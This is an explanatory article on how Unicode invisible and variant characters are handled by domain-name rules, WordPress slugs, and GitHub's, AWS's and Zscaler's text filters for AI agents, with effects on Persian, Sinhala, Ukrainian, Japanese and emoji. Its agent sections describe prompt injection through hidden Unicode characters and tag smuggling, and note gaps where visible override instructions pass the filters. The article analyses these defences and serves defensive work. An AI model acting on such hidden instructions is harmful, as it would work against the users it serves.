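The 2003 domain name standard accepted joiners when a user typed them but deleted them before looking up the name. The Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ* explains that invisible characters make it easy to imitate another name. Deleting the joiners meant that no two names could differ only by a joiner, and it seemed harmless because Unicode had originally intended them only to adjust appearance. But a Persian speaker who typed the word for "a letter" as a domain name arrived at the site called "names", and nobody could register "a letter" separately.

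The Consortium concluded in a 2007 review that a blanket ban on joiners made some words impossible to use in names. It proposed allowing joiners where ordinary spelling requires them, excluding as many positions as possible where they make no visible difference, and keeping the test simple enough to write as a short pattern. It left out uses that it considered stylistic, such as the touching consonants of classical and Buddhist texts in Sinhala.

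The standard could still have excluded Persian. In April 2008 Alireza Saleh of Iran's domain registry asked the standard's working group where to find the rule for joiners, because the drafts mentioned one but didn't contain it. Klensin (2008), in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT*, replied that the rule might permit joiners either in Indic scripts only or also in other scripts, possibly including Arabic. The group was waiting for clear advice from people who used the Arabic script.

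The final rule covers both. Faltstrom (2010), in *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, a standards document also known as RFC 5892, forbids anyone to register or even look up a name containing a joiner unless the joiner passes a test. For the non-joiner, the test works as follows:

1. If the character just before the non-joiner is a virama, accept it.
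2. Otherwise, find the nearest letter on each side, skipping marks, such as vowel signs, that do not interrupt joining.
3. Accept the non-joiner if the letter before it can connect to a following letter and the letter after it can connect to a preceding one.
4. Reject it in every other case.

Only the virama test applies to the joiner U+200D. In *RFC Errata* (2012), Faltstrom added that each non-joiner in a name must pass the test, because the original wording left this unclear for names with several.

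The Persian word for "a letter" passes at step 3 because ه can connect forward and ا can connect backward. A non-joiner between the Latin letters m and n fails because those letters never connect, so the character would have no effect. It also fails after ر in کارها ("tasks"), because ر never connects to the letter after it. The word looks the same without it, so a Persian writer who types one there out of habit can leave it out.

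The test stops someone from registering a copy of an existing name with an invisible character added. It doesn't prevent two valid names from looking similar, as the Persian words for "a letter" and "names" do in small type. The standard leaves that problem to the registries.

### Registries and browsers

Some registries use their freedom to be stricter than the standard. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ, the rules for the root zone, which holds endings such as .com, exclude the joiner U+200D because a mistake there would be especially serious. A domain ending therefore cannot spell Sri Lanka's full name correctly in Sinhala. For names registered under an ending, ICANN's model rules for Sinhala allow the joiner in a few dozen listed combinations.

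Iran's registry allows the non-joiner and bundles each name that has one with the same name without it, so both lead to the same site. The registry described this policy in 2015 in a discussion of smontagu's *Flip the switch from transitional to non-transitional IDNA2008 processing*, a proposal that Firefox stop deleting the joiners. Bundling prevents imitation while keeping the correct spelling. The drawback is that the Persian for "a letter" and "names of" have the same six letters once the non-joiner is removed, so presumably both names must belong to the same owner.

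Firefox made the change in version 45, after a long argument. Mark Davis, a co-author of Unicode's guidance on domain names, warned that an address a user had typed for years could lead to a different owner's site after an update. He wanted browsers to wait until registries had bundled or blocked the affected names. Jungshik Shin, who helped oversee Mozilla's support for international text, doubted that the test for joiners would be a perfect defense. Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that perfection was the wrong standard, since Firefox already let through imitations written entirely in another script, and that registries should speak for their own users. The risk Davis described came from the earlier practice of deleting the non-joiner as much as from the new rule, because separating two spellings is risky after software has sent them to the same place for a decade.

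Safari also stopped deleting joiners in 2016. Chrome followed much later, with a change that Acer's *Intent to Ship* announced in November 2022. At first, Chrome kept the joiners without applying the test. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) proposed adding the test from version 143 and noted that Firefox and Safari had applied it for a long time. So for more than two years Chrome accepted joiners in places where Firefox and Safari rejected them.

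This seems to have harmed hardly anyone, because joiners are rare in domain names. Acer reported that fewer than 0.001% of the addresses people typed or pasted into Chrome contained a joiner or either of two other characters affected by the change, the German ß and the Greek final ς. The only such domain with more than 50 visits in 28 days was a German football site. In 2025 Philip Jägenstedt, who worked on Chrome's later change, searched web pages for links to domain names in coded form. Of the 59,000 different names he found, only one contained a joiner, which was a typing error in a broken link.

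The search missed names written in their own script, but the two results agree, and they suggest that the test currently protects few people and that allowing joiners helps few. Persian site owners also have little reason to use the character in a domain name when the bundled version without it works everywhere. However, in *Problem with ZWNJ (Zero-width non-joiner)*, a thread on the Opera browser's forum, a Persian user wrote that many websites put the character in their page addresses because their titles contain it.

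### How WordPress came to delete it

WordPress builds the last part of a page's address, the "slug", from the page's title. The English title "My first post" becomes my-first-post. Persian titles produce Persian slugs, but the non-joiner may appear in them as the code %e2%80%8c.

WordPress began deleting the non-joiner while fixing a different problem. In 2019 dhanendran reported, in *Non-visible chars in title creates some encoded values in permalink* (ticket 47912), that text pasted from Word or a web page could bring invisible characters into a title and leave codes in the address. The first fix deleted all of these characters, but a tester noticed that this joined two words when the invisible character was a kind of space. The developers then decided to replace invisible characters that have width with hyphens and delete those that have none. Peter Wilson, a WordPress developer, reasoned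 that a character without width has no apparent content for the viewer, which is true of a stray mark in an English title but not of the Persian non-joiner.

In August 2020 a Persian user, behzadian, complained in *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)* (ticket 50924) that the code made addresses ugly, using پیامک‌ها ("text messages") as an example. behzadian wrote that removing the non-joiner would give پیامکها, "which is wrong in Persian", and proposed a hyphen instead. However, the title sounded like a request to remove the character. When a tester asked what exactly the slug should contain, nobody answered on the ticket.

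*Changeset 51984* (johnjamesjacoby, 2021) added the width rule to WordPress on 2 November 2021. When a user saves a page, the rule deletes 11 characters, including both joiners and seven direction controls, and turns 14 others into hyphens. The change came with 64 new automated checks, but those that used whole titles used English ones, such as "Nonvisible in middle of title", so they could not reveal the damage to Persian. Another developer then closed behzadian's ticket as a duplicate, although the new rule did what behzadian had called wrong. The change reached users in version 5.9 in January 2022.

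### Ticket 55189

On 17 February 2022, man4toman reported in *Automatic removal of "Zero-width non-joiner" in URL* (ticket 55189) that addresses containing the non-joiner had stopped working. The example was a slug containing نیم‌فاصله ("half-space"), the Persian name for the character. Upgrading WordPress did not change the slug, but editing and saving the old page did.

Sergey Biryukov, a WordPress developer, reproduced the fault and narrowed it down to pages, such as an "About us" page. WordPress redirected visitors from old addresses to new ones for blog posts but not for pages, so old links and search results for pages led to an error. Man4toman said many sites were affected and rated the fault critical, but nobody counted them.

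In March ironprogrammer, another contributor, called the fix "heavy-handed" and showed how it can change a word's meaning. Without its non-joiner, کلمه‌ای ("a word") becomes کلمهای, which ironprogrammer translated as "cabbages", using DuckDuckGo's automatic translator and apologizing to Persian speakers for any mistakes. The translation is sound, because kalam (کلم) is the ordinary Persian word for cabbage and کلمهای is an older, joined way of writing "cabbages of". The letters follow the same pattern as Unicode's "a letter" and "names". The title on the page stays correct, so readers see "a word" in the heading and "cabbages" in the address. The addresses of categories and tags change in the same way.

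Biryukov suggested keeping the character on sites set to certain languages, and Wilson suggested a separate setting in the code for existing slugs. Someone submitted a patch, but it needed changes and tests. The developers moved the ticket from one planned release to the next. On 23 February 2023 azaozz, a long-standing WordPress developer, argued for undoing most of the 2021 change, calling the removal of meaningful characters "tampering" with what users had written. Later that day the developers moved the ticket to "Future Release", a category with no date.

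In April 2026, man4toman's ticket was still open with the status "new". *Changeset 61061* (westonruter, 2025) had edited the same function in October 2025 to handle a type of hyphen, but it did not change the deletion of joiners.

### The two designs compared

| Text in an address | Domain name rule since 2010 | WordPress since 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter", with its non-joiner | Accepts it | Changes it to "names" |
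| Sinhala "Sri", with its joiner | Accepts it, unless the registry is stricter | Misspells it |
| Non-joiner between two Latin letters | Rejects the name | Deletes the character |
| Zero-width space | Rejects the name | Deletes the character |
| Emoji built with a joiner | Rejects the name | Breaks it into separate emoji |

Both designs keep hidden joiners out of English words, but the context rule is clearly better for Persian and Sinhala. It takes more work to build because software needs a table of which letters connect, and the table has to be checked against new versions of Unicode. Deleting joiners takes a few lines of code and works the same way everywhere.

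WordPress deletes the non-joiner from page addresses, a harsher rule than the one for domain names, even though the threat is much smaller in page addresses. Anyone can register a domain name that resembles a bank's, but the addresses within a site normally belong to one owner, who has no reason to imitate their own pages. Ticket 47912 was meant to make addresses tidier and doesn't mention an attack.

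The mistakes also differ in how easily a writer can fix them. As azaozz pointed out, a writer can usually see an unwanted code in a slug and remove it by hand. But a Persian writer who puts the missing non-joiner back will lose it again on saving.

Deletion affects Persian far more often than English, because Persian needs the non-joiner for everyday endings and prefixes, while apostrophes are optional in most English titles. A defender of deletion could still fairly compare the two, since English loses its apostrophes in domain names. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ gives the example of "can't" and "cant", and "she'll" and "shell" are another such pair.

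WordPress could apply the domain name test to slugs, keeping joiners that pass and deleting the rest. Unlike Biryukov's suggestion, this would also protect a Persian post on a site set to English. Some addresses would still contain the codes that behzadian originally complained about. Behzadian's solution, a hyphen, avoids the codes and keeps the letters in their proper shapes, because ه does not connect to a hyphen. It would work well for the Persian non-joiner, but the submitted code also replaced the joiner U+200D, and a hyphen there would cut the Sinhala "Sri" in two.

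## GitHub's text cleaning for AI agents

GitHub deletes the Persian non-joiner from text that AI agents read. (An AI agent is an AI model that can carry out tasks with software tools.) Its reason is more serious than that of WordPress, which deleted the character to keep web addresses tidy. Text that a person cannot see may still reach the model, so someone who writes in a public discussion could give an agent instructions that its user never notices. GitHub described this risk when it announced its text cleaning in December 2025.

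GitHub cleans text in two products, each with its own filter. The GitHub MCP server connects agents to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Its filter cleans issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) before an agent reads them. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project's maintainers describe a chore in plain language and have an agent do it on GitHub's machines. Its filter cleans both what the agent reads and what it publishes, so other people may see the filter's errors.

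### The request behind the server's filter

The server's filter began as a request by SamMorrowDrums in *Invisible character filtering*, an issue in the server's own project. The aim was to make prompt injection visible, so that a user who checks what an agent reads and does could work out why it was behaving strangely. SamMorrowDrums did not expect the filter to stop prompt injection. It was to use plain string rules, with no AI models or language processing, and to be on by default, with a switch to turn it off. It was to remove only clear cases, to avoid filtering out "lots of false positives".

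Plain string rules are predictable and take little compute, but a fixed list of characters can cause very few errors in English and a great many in Persian. The request does not mention languages. GitHub's announcement describes the finished cleaning as on by default and does not mention a way to turn it off.

### What the server deletes

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of the filter's code. The filter checks each code point in a text and removes those on its list. The list has 118 code points, 96 of them tag characters.

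| Deleted characters | Who uses them | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner | Persian writers, among others | Misspells words and sometimes turns one word into another |
| U+200E and U+200F, direction marks | People who mix Arabic or Hebrew with Latin text | Can move punctuation to the wrong side of a word on the screen |
| U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069, paired direction controls | The same people | Can scramble the displayed order of a mixed line |
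| U+180E, the Mongolian vowel separator | People who write Mongolian in its traditional script | Gives the last vowel of some words the wrong shape |
| U+E0020 to U+E007F, tag characters | Anyone who types the flag of England, Scotland or Wales | Leaves a plain black flag |
| U+200B, the zero-width space | Thai and Khmer writers | Removes the places where a line may break |
| U+00AD, the soft hyphen | Typesetters, especially for languages with long words | Removes the places where a word may break with a hyphen |
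| U+2060 and U+FEFF | Typesetters who want to keep text on one line; U+FEFF can also mark the start of a file | Allows a line to break in an unwanted place |
| U+2061 to U+2064, invisible mathematical signs | Mathematical software | Removes the signal that, for example, ab means a times b |
| U+E0001, an old language tag | Practically nobody now | Nothing |

Removing the characters in the lower half of the table is mostly harmless. Where a line breaks makes no difference to an AI model, and few bug reports contain invisible multiplication signs.

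Removing direction marks can garble text for human readers. If an Arabic sentence mentions the programming language C++ without a left-to-right mark after the name, the plus signs can appear on the wrong side of the letter, as ++C. A model loses little or nothing when the mark is removed, because it reads characters in the order they are stored, not the order they are displayed. But if the agent copies the sentence into a reply or document, people may see the garbled version.

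Most Persian words also remain understandable without their non-joiners. Many people leave the character out in casual writing, and a model that has learned Persian from the web has seen plenty of such text. But a bug report may be about the spelling itself. In a complaint about WordPress, behzadian contrasted پیامک‌ها, the correct spelling of "text messages", with پیامکها, the version without the non-joiner. If behzadian had filed it on GitHub, the filter would have removed the non-joiner from the first spelling. An agent reading the report through the MCP server would have seen the same word twice and could not have fixed the bug.

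An agent can also make the loss permanent, because the server lets agents write issues as well as read them. If a user asks an agent to fix a typo in a Persian issue, the agent works from a copy without non-joiners and may save that copy over the original. A good model might restore the missing characters using what it has learned of Persian, but it has no record of which ones the writer typed. Until an agent overwrites it, the original stays intact on GitHub, so the server's rule is milder than WordPress's.

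The filter's tests, which Glama also hosts, would not have revealed these problems to anyone working on it. They include 20 sample texts, one of which checks that the filter preserves Chinese and Greek letters and a globe emoji. The non-joiner, the direction marks and the Mongolian vowel separator appear only in English text, mostly between "Hello" and "World", where they have no purpose, and the tests pass if the filter deletes them. The sample labelled as a real-world example is an English title about fixing a login bug. None of the samples contains a Persian, Arabic, Hebrew or Mongolian word, or a flag emoji.

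### The joiner that the server keeps

The list leaves out U+200D, the zero-width joiner, so emoji that contain it reach the model intact, as does the Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in Sri Lanka. GitHub gives no reason for the omission in the code's comments or in its announcement, and SamMorrowDrums does not discuss the joiner in the request either. The obvious guess is that GitHub wanted to preserve emoji.

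If the guess is right, GitHub already accepts that an invisible character can stay when ordinary text needs it, and that reason applies at least as well to Persian as to the family emoji. There is also no obvious security reason to treat the two characters differently, since a filter that allows one invisible character gains little by deleting the other.

Lists like this one probably spread because programmers copy them. UnicodeFYI's *حرف غير مرئي*, an Arabic-language reference page about invisible characters, includes a code example with the Persian verb می‌کنم ("I do") and a comment that the non-joiner makes it correct. The page's security section has a function that removes all format characters, a Unicode category that includes the non-joiner. A programmer who copied the function and ran it on the page's own example would misspell the verb.

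### The Agentic Workflows change of February 2026

Agentic Workflows has much more protection around the agent than the MCP server can provide. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes layers that include a firewall, limits on which tools an agent can call, and cleaning of its output. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent has read-only permissions. Anything it tries to publish goes into a queue, where a separate AI model checks it for leaked secrets and malicious code before another program posts it. The text filter treats joiners more harshly than the server's does, even though these other protections could allow it to be gentler.

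GitHub's pull request *Add Unicode hardening to markdown sanitization functions* (2026) introduced the rule. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, wrote it, and the maintainer pelikhan merged it on 10 February 2026. The new code deletes 14 invisible characters, including both joiners and nine direction controls, from ordinary text and issue labels. It also converts full-width characters, which are common in Chinese and Japanese, to their ordinary forms.

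Copilot also reviewed the change, which came with 220 tests, and warned that deleting the joiner may break emoji for families and professions. It added that the emoji tests covered only a waving hand, a globe, a bug and some sparkles. Each of those is a single code point, so the tests would pass even if the filter broke emoji that contain joiners.

The review suggested either an exception for joiners between emoji or a note in the documentation that the filter breaks some emoji for security. Pelikhan marked the change as ready at 15:33 and merged it at 15:35. The review's comments come after the merge in the pull request's timeline, so pelikhan had probably not seen them before merging. The pull request has no reply to them. A later issue about the same function in version 0.68.3 does not mention an exception for emoji, and that version apparently still deleted the joiner.

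The exception suggested in Copilot's review would have recognized emoji by a few ranges of code points and checked the characters on either side of the joiner. It would have missed emoji such as the heart on fire, where a variation selector comes between the heart and the joiner. The review also didn't cover the languages that need the joiners, although the same line of code removes the non-joiner from Persian and the joiner from Sinhala.

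### A family emoji and a flag after cleaning

In *Line Wraps and the Zero-Width Joiner* (2025), Martin Wierschin, a former developer of the word processor Nisus, explains that the joiner signals software to draw the characters on either side of it as a single image.

The family emoji 👨‍👩‍👧‍👦 consists of seven code points:

1. a man, U+1F468
2. a joiner, U+200D
3. a woman, U+1F469
4. a joiner
5. a girl, U+1F467
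6. a joiner
7. a boy, U+1F466

The Agentic Workflows filter deletes the three joiners, leaving four separate people (👨👩👧👦) displayed in a row at full size. Most readers and models would still interpret them as a group, but other emoji lose more of their meaning.

| Emoji | Sequence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Family with two fathers | Man, joiner, man, joiner, girl | Two men and a girl |
| Male health worker | Man, joiner, medical symbol | A man and a medical symbol |
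| Rainbow flag | White flag, joiner, rainbow | A white flag and a rainbow |
| Head shaking "no" | Smiling face, joiner, two-way arrow | A smile and an arrow |

The last one can reverse an answer. If someone replies to "Can we merge this?" with a shaking head, meaning no, the cleaning turns the reply into a smile next to an arrow, which an agent may well take as a yes.

The two GitHub products can also clean the same comment differently. In Agentic Workflows, the agent receives a cleaned copy of the text that started its job and can also fetch issues through the MCP server. Under the rules above, it would read four people in the starting text and one family in the fetched copy.

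Some flag emoji, such as that of the United States, consist of two special letters (U and S), while others use tag characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, lists the code points in the flag of England: a waving black flag (U+1F3F4), five invisible tag letters (g, b, e, n and g), and a tag character that ends the sequence. Scotland and Wales use the same black flag with different letters.

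When the MCP server deletes the tag characters, all three flags become 🏴. A comment that says "Welsh translation" next to the flag is still clear. But if a report uses the emoji to say that a website's menu has swapped the flags of Scotland and Wales, the agent sees two identical black flags. The black flag also has meanings of its own, including anarchism, which it has symbolized since the nineteenth century.

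AWS acknowledges that cleaning can produce these black flags but says the problem doesn't affect "most business-critical operations". That seems fair for a bank's chatbot, but less so for a football site or the Welsh government.

### Cyrillic letters turned into Latin ones

Agentic Workflows later gained a table that replaces lookalike characters with Latin letters to catch disguised secrets. If an attacker tricks an agent into publishing a password in altered letters, a search for the password might miss it unless the filter converts the letters first. GitHub's documentation also mentions visual spoofing, meaning text that imitates other text to deceive a reader.

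An automated tool filed an issue with GitHub about version 0.68.3 that describes part of the table. The table turns the Ukrainian letter і (U+0456) into the Latin i, and the Macedonian letter ѕ (U+0455) into the Latin s. The issue includes a request for the developers to add the capitals of both letters. It gives an example of an English word with Cyrillic letters in the middle, but doesn't mention leaving whole Cyrillic words unchanged.

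The cleaning therefore changes ordinary Ukrainian text. The letter і makes up about one in twenty letters in Ukrainian and is also the word for "and", so practically every paragraph contains several. The word місто ("city") comes out with a Latin i after the Cyrillic м. It looks the same to a reader, which is why the table exists. But a search for the correct spelling will normally miss it, a spelling checker may underline it, and a Ukrainian file name with the wrong letter will not match the file.

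The effect on Russian is less clear. Russian uses neither і nor ѕ, so these two entries don't change it. But the issue's recommendation to check the table for gaps "at less common codepoints" suggests that the common Cyrillic lookalikes, such as а, е, о, р and с, are already in it. If they are, the filter changes more than a third of the letters in ordinary Russian text. The word роса, which Chrome shows in coded form under .com because it looks like "poca", would become "poca".

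Other people also see the altered letters, because the filter runs on text that the agent publishes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines the cleaning as the removal of potentially malicious patterns "while preserving legitimate content", but the filter alters the letters in legitimate Ukrainian comments. The specification recommends tests with malicious input, forbidden links and attempts to exceed limits, but none specifically for whether harmless text stays unchanged.

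The filter seems to keep growing in one direction mainly because of which problems get reported. Automated security testing finds characters missing from the table, and each finding produces an issue with a suggested line of code and a test for the new letter. When the filter puts a Latin i in a Ukrainian developer's comment, the developer sees nothing wrong and files nothing. The issue also proposes comparing the table with Unicode's full list of lookalikes, but paultendo notes that the list is for detecting lookalikes, not rewriting text.

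GitHub could keep the protection against disguised secrets without changing anyone's spelling. The filter could convert a temporary copy, search the copy for secrets, and publish the original if the search finds nothing. The AI model that checks the agent's output could read both versions. Only the protection against visual spoofing requires changing the published text, and the filter could limit those changes to words that mix scripts.

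Ona, which provides a platform for AI coding agents, applies this kind of rule to the instructions that users give to agents. It flags a lookalike character only in a word that mixes scripts. Its documentation gives a fully Cyrillic word in a Russian sentence as an example of what the rule doesn't flag. If a user pasted in a Ukrainian comment that had been through GitHub's filter, Ona's rule would probably flag місто, because GitHub's filter would have put a Latin letter in the word.

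### Narrower rules for invisible characters

AWS's guide recommends deleting only the Unicode tag characters. Its sample code removes the 128 code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F, along with unpaired surrogates, which are halves of characters that don't occur in normal text. This leaves Persian, Arabic, Mongolian and Sinhala text unchanged, as well as family and profession emoji, but it breaks three flag emoji. AWS advises customers to keep their other defenses against prompt injection, so this narrow rule does not have to catch everything.

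Unicode recommends only three flags of this kind for general use, so a filter could also keep those exact sequences and delete all other tag characters. Each sequence is a fixed string that the reader sees as a flag, so it cannot carry a hidden message.

AWS also describes a setting that rejects text containing tag characters instead of cleaning it. With that setting, a single Welsh flag could block an otherwise ordinary message. AWS tells customers to test the setting on their expected traffic to make sure it does not cause false positives.

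A filter could decide which joiners to keep by combining the rule for domain names, which accepts them where they change the shape of neighboring letters, with the Unicode Consortium's published list of emoji sequences. It would then keep the Persian non-joiner, the Sinhala joiner and the family emoji, and remove joiners that have no effect. A non-joiner between "Hello" and "World" would still be removed, so the existing tests for it would pass. Somebody would have to update the emoji list about once a year, and new emoji would break between updates. This is a modest amount of work for a company that already maintains both filters.

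The best argument for GitHub's approach is that a context rule lets through more invisible characters than a ban does, and a determined attacker may find some use for them. An agent with access to private code can do a lot of damage, while a missing non-joiner usually does very little, so it may be reasonable to delete the character even though it is nearly always harmless. The argument is stronger for long runs of invisible characters, which no language needs, than for one non-joiner between two Persian letters, which cannot hold an instruction. It is weaker for Agentic Workflows, where the agent cannot publish anything directly.

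Deletion also does less for the user than SamMorrowDrums requested. The function in the MCP server returns only the cleaned text, so neither the user nor the model learns that anything was removed. A user who received a text full of hidden characters would probably want to know. The server could report how many characters it removed or replace them with a visible mark. Marking every non-joiner would make Persian unreadable, so visible marks would work only if a context rule first let the ordinary ones through.

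GitHub's website leaves the text of files unchanged and shows a warning, such as the banner for direction controls. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a similar notice for hidden Unicode text, partly because AI may interpret such a file differently from how it looks. A Persian translator can see the notice and keep working. But the notice only helps if somebody reads it, and nobody is there to read it when an agent runs overnight. For such agents, SamMorrowDrums recommended treating all outside text as potentially hostile, whether or not a filter has cleaned it.

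Some companies delete more than GitHub does. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes the filter that the network security company runs on all text its MCP server returns. The filter removes both joiners, the direction controls, every other format character, private-use characters, and any code point that Unicode has not assigned. It also removes newly assigned characters, such as the Omani currency sign, until someone updates the software.

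Zscaler's filter is on by default, and the company deliberately made it awkward to turn off. Yet the threat seems smaller than on GitHub, where strangers can write in public projects, because the customer's own administrators write the text that Zscaler filters, such as location names and rule descriptions. Zscaler acknowledges that the filter lets through a description that openly tells the agent to ignore its instructions.

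Since visible instructions get through all these filters, GitHub also offers protection that does not examine the text. Its announcement introduced a "lockdown mode" for the MCP server. In public repositories, this mode shows an agent only text from people with permission to change the project's code. Agentic Workflows has a more flexible version. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that this version judges each item by its author's relationship to the project and by the checks the item has passed. GitHub Next calls filtering by content a cat-and-mouse game, in which maintainers must keep deciding how strict to be before false positives make the system unusable.

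Filtering by author treats trusted Persian and English contributors the same, and it stops visible attacks as well as hidden ones. But it also hides every harmless report that a newcomer writes. In a project whose maintainers all write in English, many of the people who report problems with Persian or Mongolian text will be newcomers, and under lockdown mode the agent would not see their reports.

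## Full-width and variant characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean

Besides deleting invisible characters, GitHub's Agentic Workflows filter converts full-width characters, such as Ａ, to ordinary ones, such as A. Otherwise, attackers could evade a simple search by writing a forbidden word in full-width letters. But Chinese and Japanese writers use full-width punctuation every day, and more thorough conversions also change company signs, numbered lists and people's names. Web firewalls, which screen what visitors send to a website, convert text only to inspect it, but a bad conversion can make an ordinary Japanese word look like an attack and block the visitor's form.

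### Two widths for one letter

Older East Asian computer systems stored a Latin letter in one byte and a Chinese character in two, and displayed the Chinese character twice as wide. Many also had a second set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks, called full-width forms, that took two bytes and filled the same square as a Chinese character. Japanese systems also had half-width katakana, a narrow version of the syllabary used mainly for foreign words. Lunde (2026), the editor of Unicode's annex on character width, explains that Unicode generally does not give a character separate code points for different widths. It made an exception for these sets so that programs could convert text from the older systems to Unicode and back.

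The 94 full-width forms from U+FF01 to U+FF5E follow the order of ASCII, so a program can fold them into ASCII by subtracting 65,248 from each code point. An early firewall rule, which the security company LevelBlue still has on its website, instead rejected any request that contained a character from this part of Unicode in one non-standard web encoding. Browsers don't use that encoding for ordinary web forms, so the rule should rarely affect Japanese visitors.

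### A Japanese sentence after folding

A shop's website might have this exchange ("Are you open tomorrow (Saturday) too? Yes, we open at 10. Please come!"):

明日（土曜日）も開いていますか？はい、10時から営業します。ぜひお越しください！

After folding, it reads:

明日(土曜日)も開いていますか?はい、10時から営業します。ぜひお越しください!

The brackets, question mark and exclamation mark have become ASCII. The comma 、 (U+3001) and full stop 。 (U+3002) are unchanged because they are not full-width versions of ASCII characters and so lie outside the range. The result mixes two styles of punctuation. It also looks cramped, because a full-width question mark includes its own white space, while the ASCII one sits right against the next word.

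Folding harms Chinese text more because the ordinary Chinese comma, ， (U+FF0C), is inside the range, as are the colon and semicolon. It changes nearly every comma in a Chinese text but no full stops. Korean text hardly changes, since modern Korean uses spaces and mostly ASCII punctuation.

Readers can still understand all of this, so the harm is usually small. It can be larger on a site like GitHub, where some ASCII symbols control formatting. If someone writes ＊注意＊ ("caution") with full-width asterisks, the asterisks appear as typed. Folding turns them into ASCII asterisks, which mark italics, so they disappear and the word is italicized.

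The filter doesn't convert the full-width space (U+3000), which Japanese writers use to indent paragraphs. When reviewing the change, Copilot suggested converting it too, but said the omission might be deliberate, to preserve formatting.

As with lookalike letters, the filter could search a converted copy of the text instead. Folding replaces each character with exactly one other, so a match's position in the copy shows which word to act on in the original.

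### What NFKC merges

NFKC, the stronger form of normalization, includes width folding and makes many other changes. The Unicode Consortium's annex on normalization gives the example of katakana, whose half-width and full-width versions are equivalent only under the stronger forms.

| Original | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ﾔﾏﾀﾞ | ヤマダ | The surname Yamada in half-width katakana now matches the usual form |
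| ㎏ | kg | Harmless almost everywhere |
| ㈱ | (株) | The sign for a stock company becomes a bracketed abbreviation |
| ㍿ | 株式会社 | Another sign for the same thing becomes the full words |
| ①10個、②20個 | 110個、220個 | "(1) 10 pieces, (2) 20 pieces" becomes "110 pieces, 220 pieces" |
| 10² | 102 | One hundred becomes one hundred and two |

The first row is the best argument for NFKC. Japanese banks have long used half-width katakana for the names on transfers, and a clerk who types ヤマダ wants to find those payments. If a program normalizes both the query and a separate search index, the clerk finds them and the stored text stays the same. NFKC doesn't solve every search problem, though. The company signs ㍿ and ㈱ mean the same thing, but NFKC converts them to different text, so a search for 株式会社 will find ㍿ and miss ㈱ unless the program also has a list of synonyms.

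The last two rows show what happens when a program stores the normalized text. The meaning of the circled number and the superscript depended entirely on their form, and the original can't be recovered from the result. An order for 110 pieces looks normal, so neither the warehouse nor the customer has reason to suspect the filter.

### Variant characters in names

In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, NFC, the milder form of normalization, removed almost none of the hidden marks in text. It changes some characters in Japanese names, although programmers generally regard it as safe. U+FA19 is an older form of 神 ("god"), which appears in surnames such as Kamiya. Every form of normalization replaces it with U+795E, the usual modern form. U+FA10, an older form of the character in surnames such as Ōtsuka, likewise becomes U+585C.

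Normalization defeats the purpose of giving some variant characters separate code points. *Every character has a story #32* (2010), a blog post, discusses U+FA47, which Unicode added so that text in a Japanese standard could be converted to Unicode and back unchanged. Normalizing the text even once between the two conversions breaks this. Unicode documented in 1999 that all normalization forms replace such characters.

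In Korean text, normalization can also remove information about pronunciation. An older Korean standard listed some Chinese characters once for each pronunciation, so 樂 has several code points that look identical. Normalization merges them, so a program can no longer use the code point to help convert the character to the Korean alphabet or sort it.

Unicode handles variants by adding an invisible variation selector after the ordinary character, and normalization leaves the selector in place. For example, the Tokyo ward of Katsushika and the city of Katsuragi use slightly different forms of the same character, U+845B, and a selector can record which form is meant.

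The Unicode Consortium keeps a public database of registered pairs of characters and selectors. It lists 14,684 pairs in its largest collection, Adobe-Japan1. Moji_Joho, which serves Japanese administration, had 11,392 after an update in August 2026, and KRName has 36.

A sanitizer that deletes every variation selector therefore removes the standard way of distinguishing the variants. The character remains, but in the default form of the reader's font. Attacks on AI models use long runs of selectors, but a name needs at most one after each character, and only in a registered pair. The six collections list a total of 39,509 pairs, some more than once, so a filter could easily check each character and its selector against a current copy of the database and delete only the selectors that aren't in a registered pair.

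### Official records in Japan

Variants matter in Japan partly because officials have treated them as part of a person's name. Takada (2009), of Japan's National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics, noted that administrative records sometimes count a difference in design alone as a different character. The institute's researchers therefore had to compare shapes more closely than a dictionary normally would. They checked each character against seven dictionaries and, if it appeared in none, looked for evidence elsewhere, including place names and signs in the street.

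The Japanese cabinet later decided that new government systems should in principle use the resulting set, according to *Unicode IVD*, a page about the Moji_Joho collection. Moving local governments to one set has taken longer. Many had created their own characters for residents' names, which other offices' computers couldn't display. The Digital Agency's *地方公共団体情報システムにおける文字の標準化に関する有識者会議（第3回）* (2026), papers from an expert meeting on standardizing these characters, sets out a roadmap. The agency defined the common set in March 2024 and built an AI tool that suggests matches for local characters. Most systems have until 2030 to switch, and family registers have a separate transition period.

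The common set will not preserve every difference. The Digital Agency also published a table of substitutes for systems that support only an older, smaller standard. In March 2025 one of its working groups discussed how to tell residents, in plain language, that some characters in their names would be merged with variants considered to differ only in design, and what this would mean for them. Another group considered characters from family registers that match nothing in the set. Municipalities are to register such characters locally for the time being and report them to the agency.

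This merging, which is not a security measure, shows how to change people's names with some care. It has a published table, a procedure for exceptions and a plan to inform those affected. A sanitizer that drops a variation selector usually has none of these.

That may be acceptable for an online shop, since a parcel will arrive with either form of the name on the label. The risk is greater when a bank or an employer compares a name character by character with an official document. If only one side has normalized the name, the same person appears to have two names, unless the program compares normalized copies of both.

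### Word lists in text without spaces

An English word filter can avoid many errors by matching only whole words, with a space or punctuation mark on either side. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Khmer text has no spaces between words, so a simple filter searches for a banned string anywhere in the text and can find it across the boundary between two harmless words. A search for 京都 (Kyoto), for example, also finds 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis), which consists of 東京 (Tokyo) and 都 (metropolis).

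The best-known Chinese example is 24口交换机, a 24-port network switch. 口 means "port" and 交换机 means "switch", but the adjacent characters 口交 mean "oral sex", so filters that search for that string block discussions of network switches.

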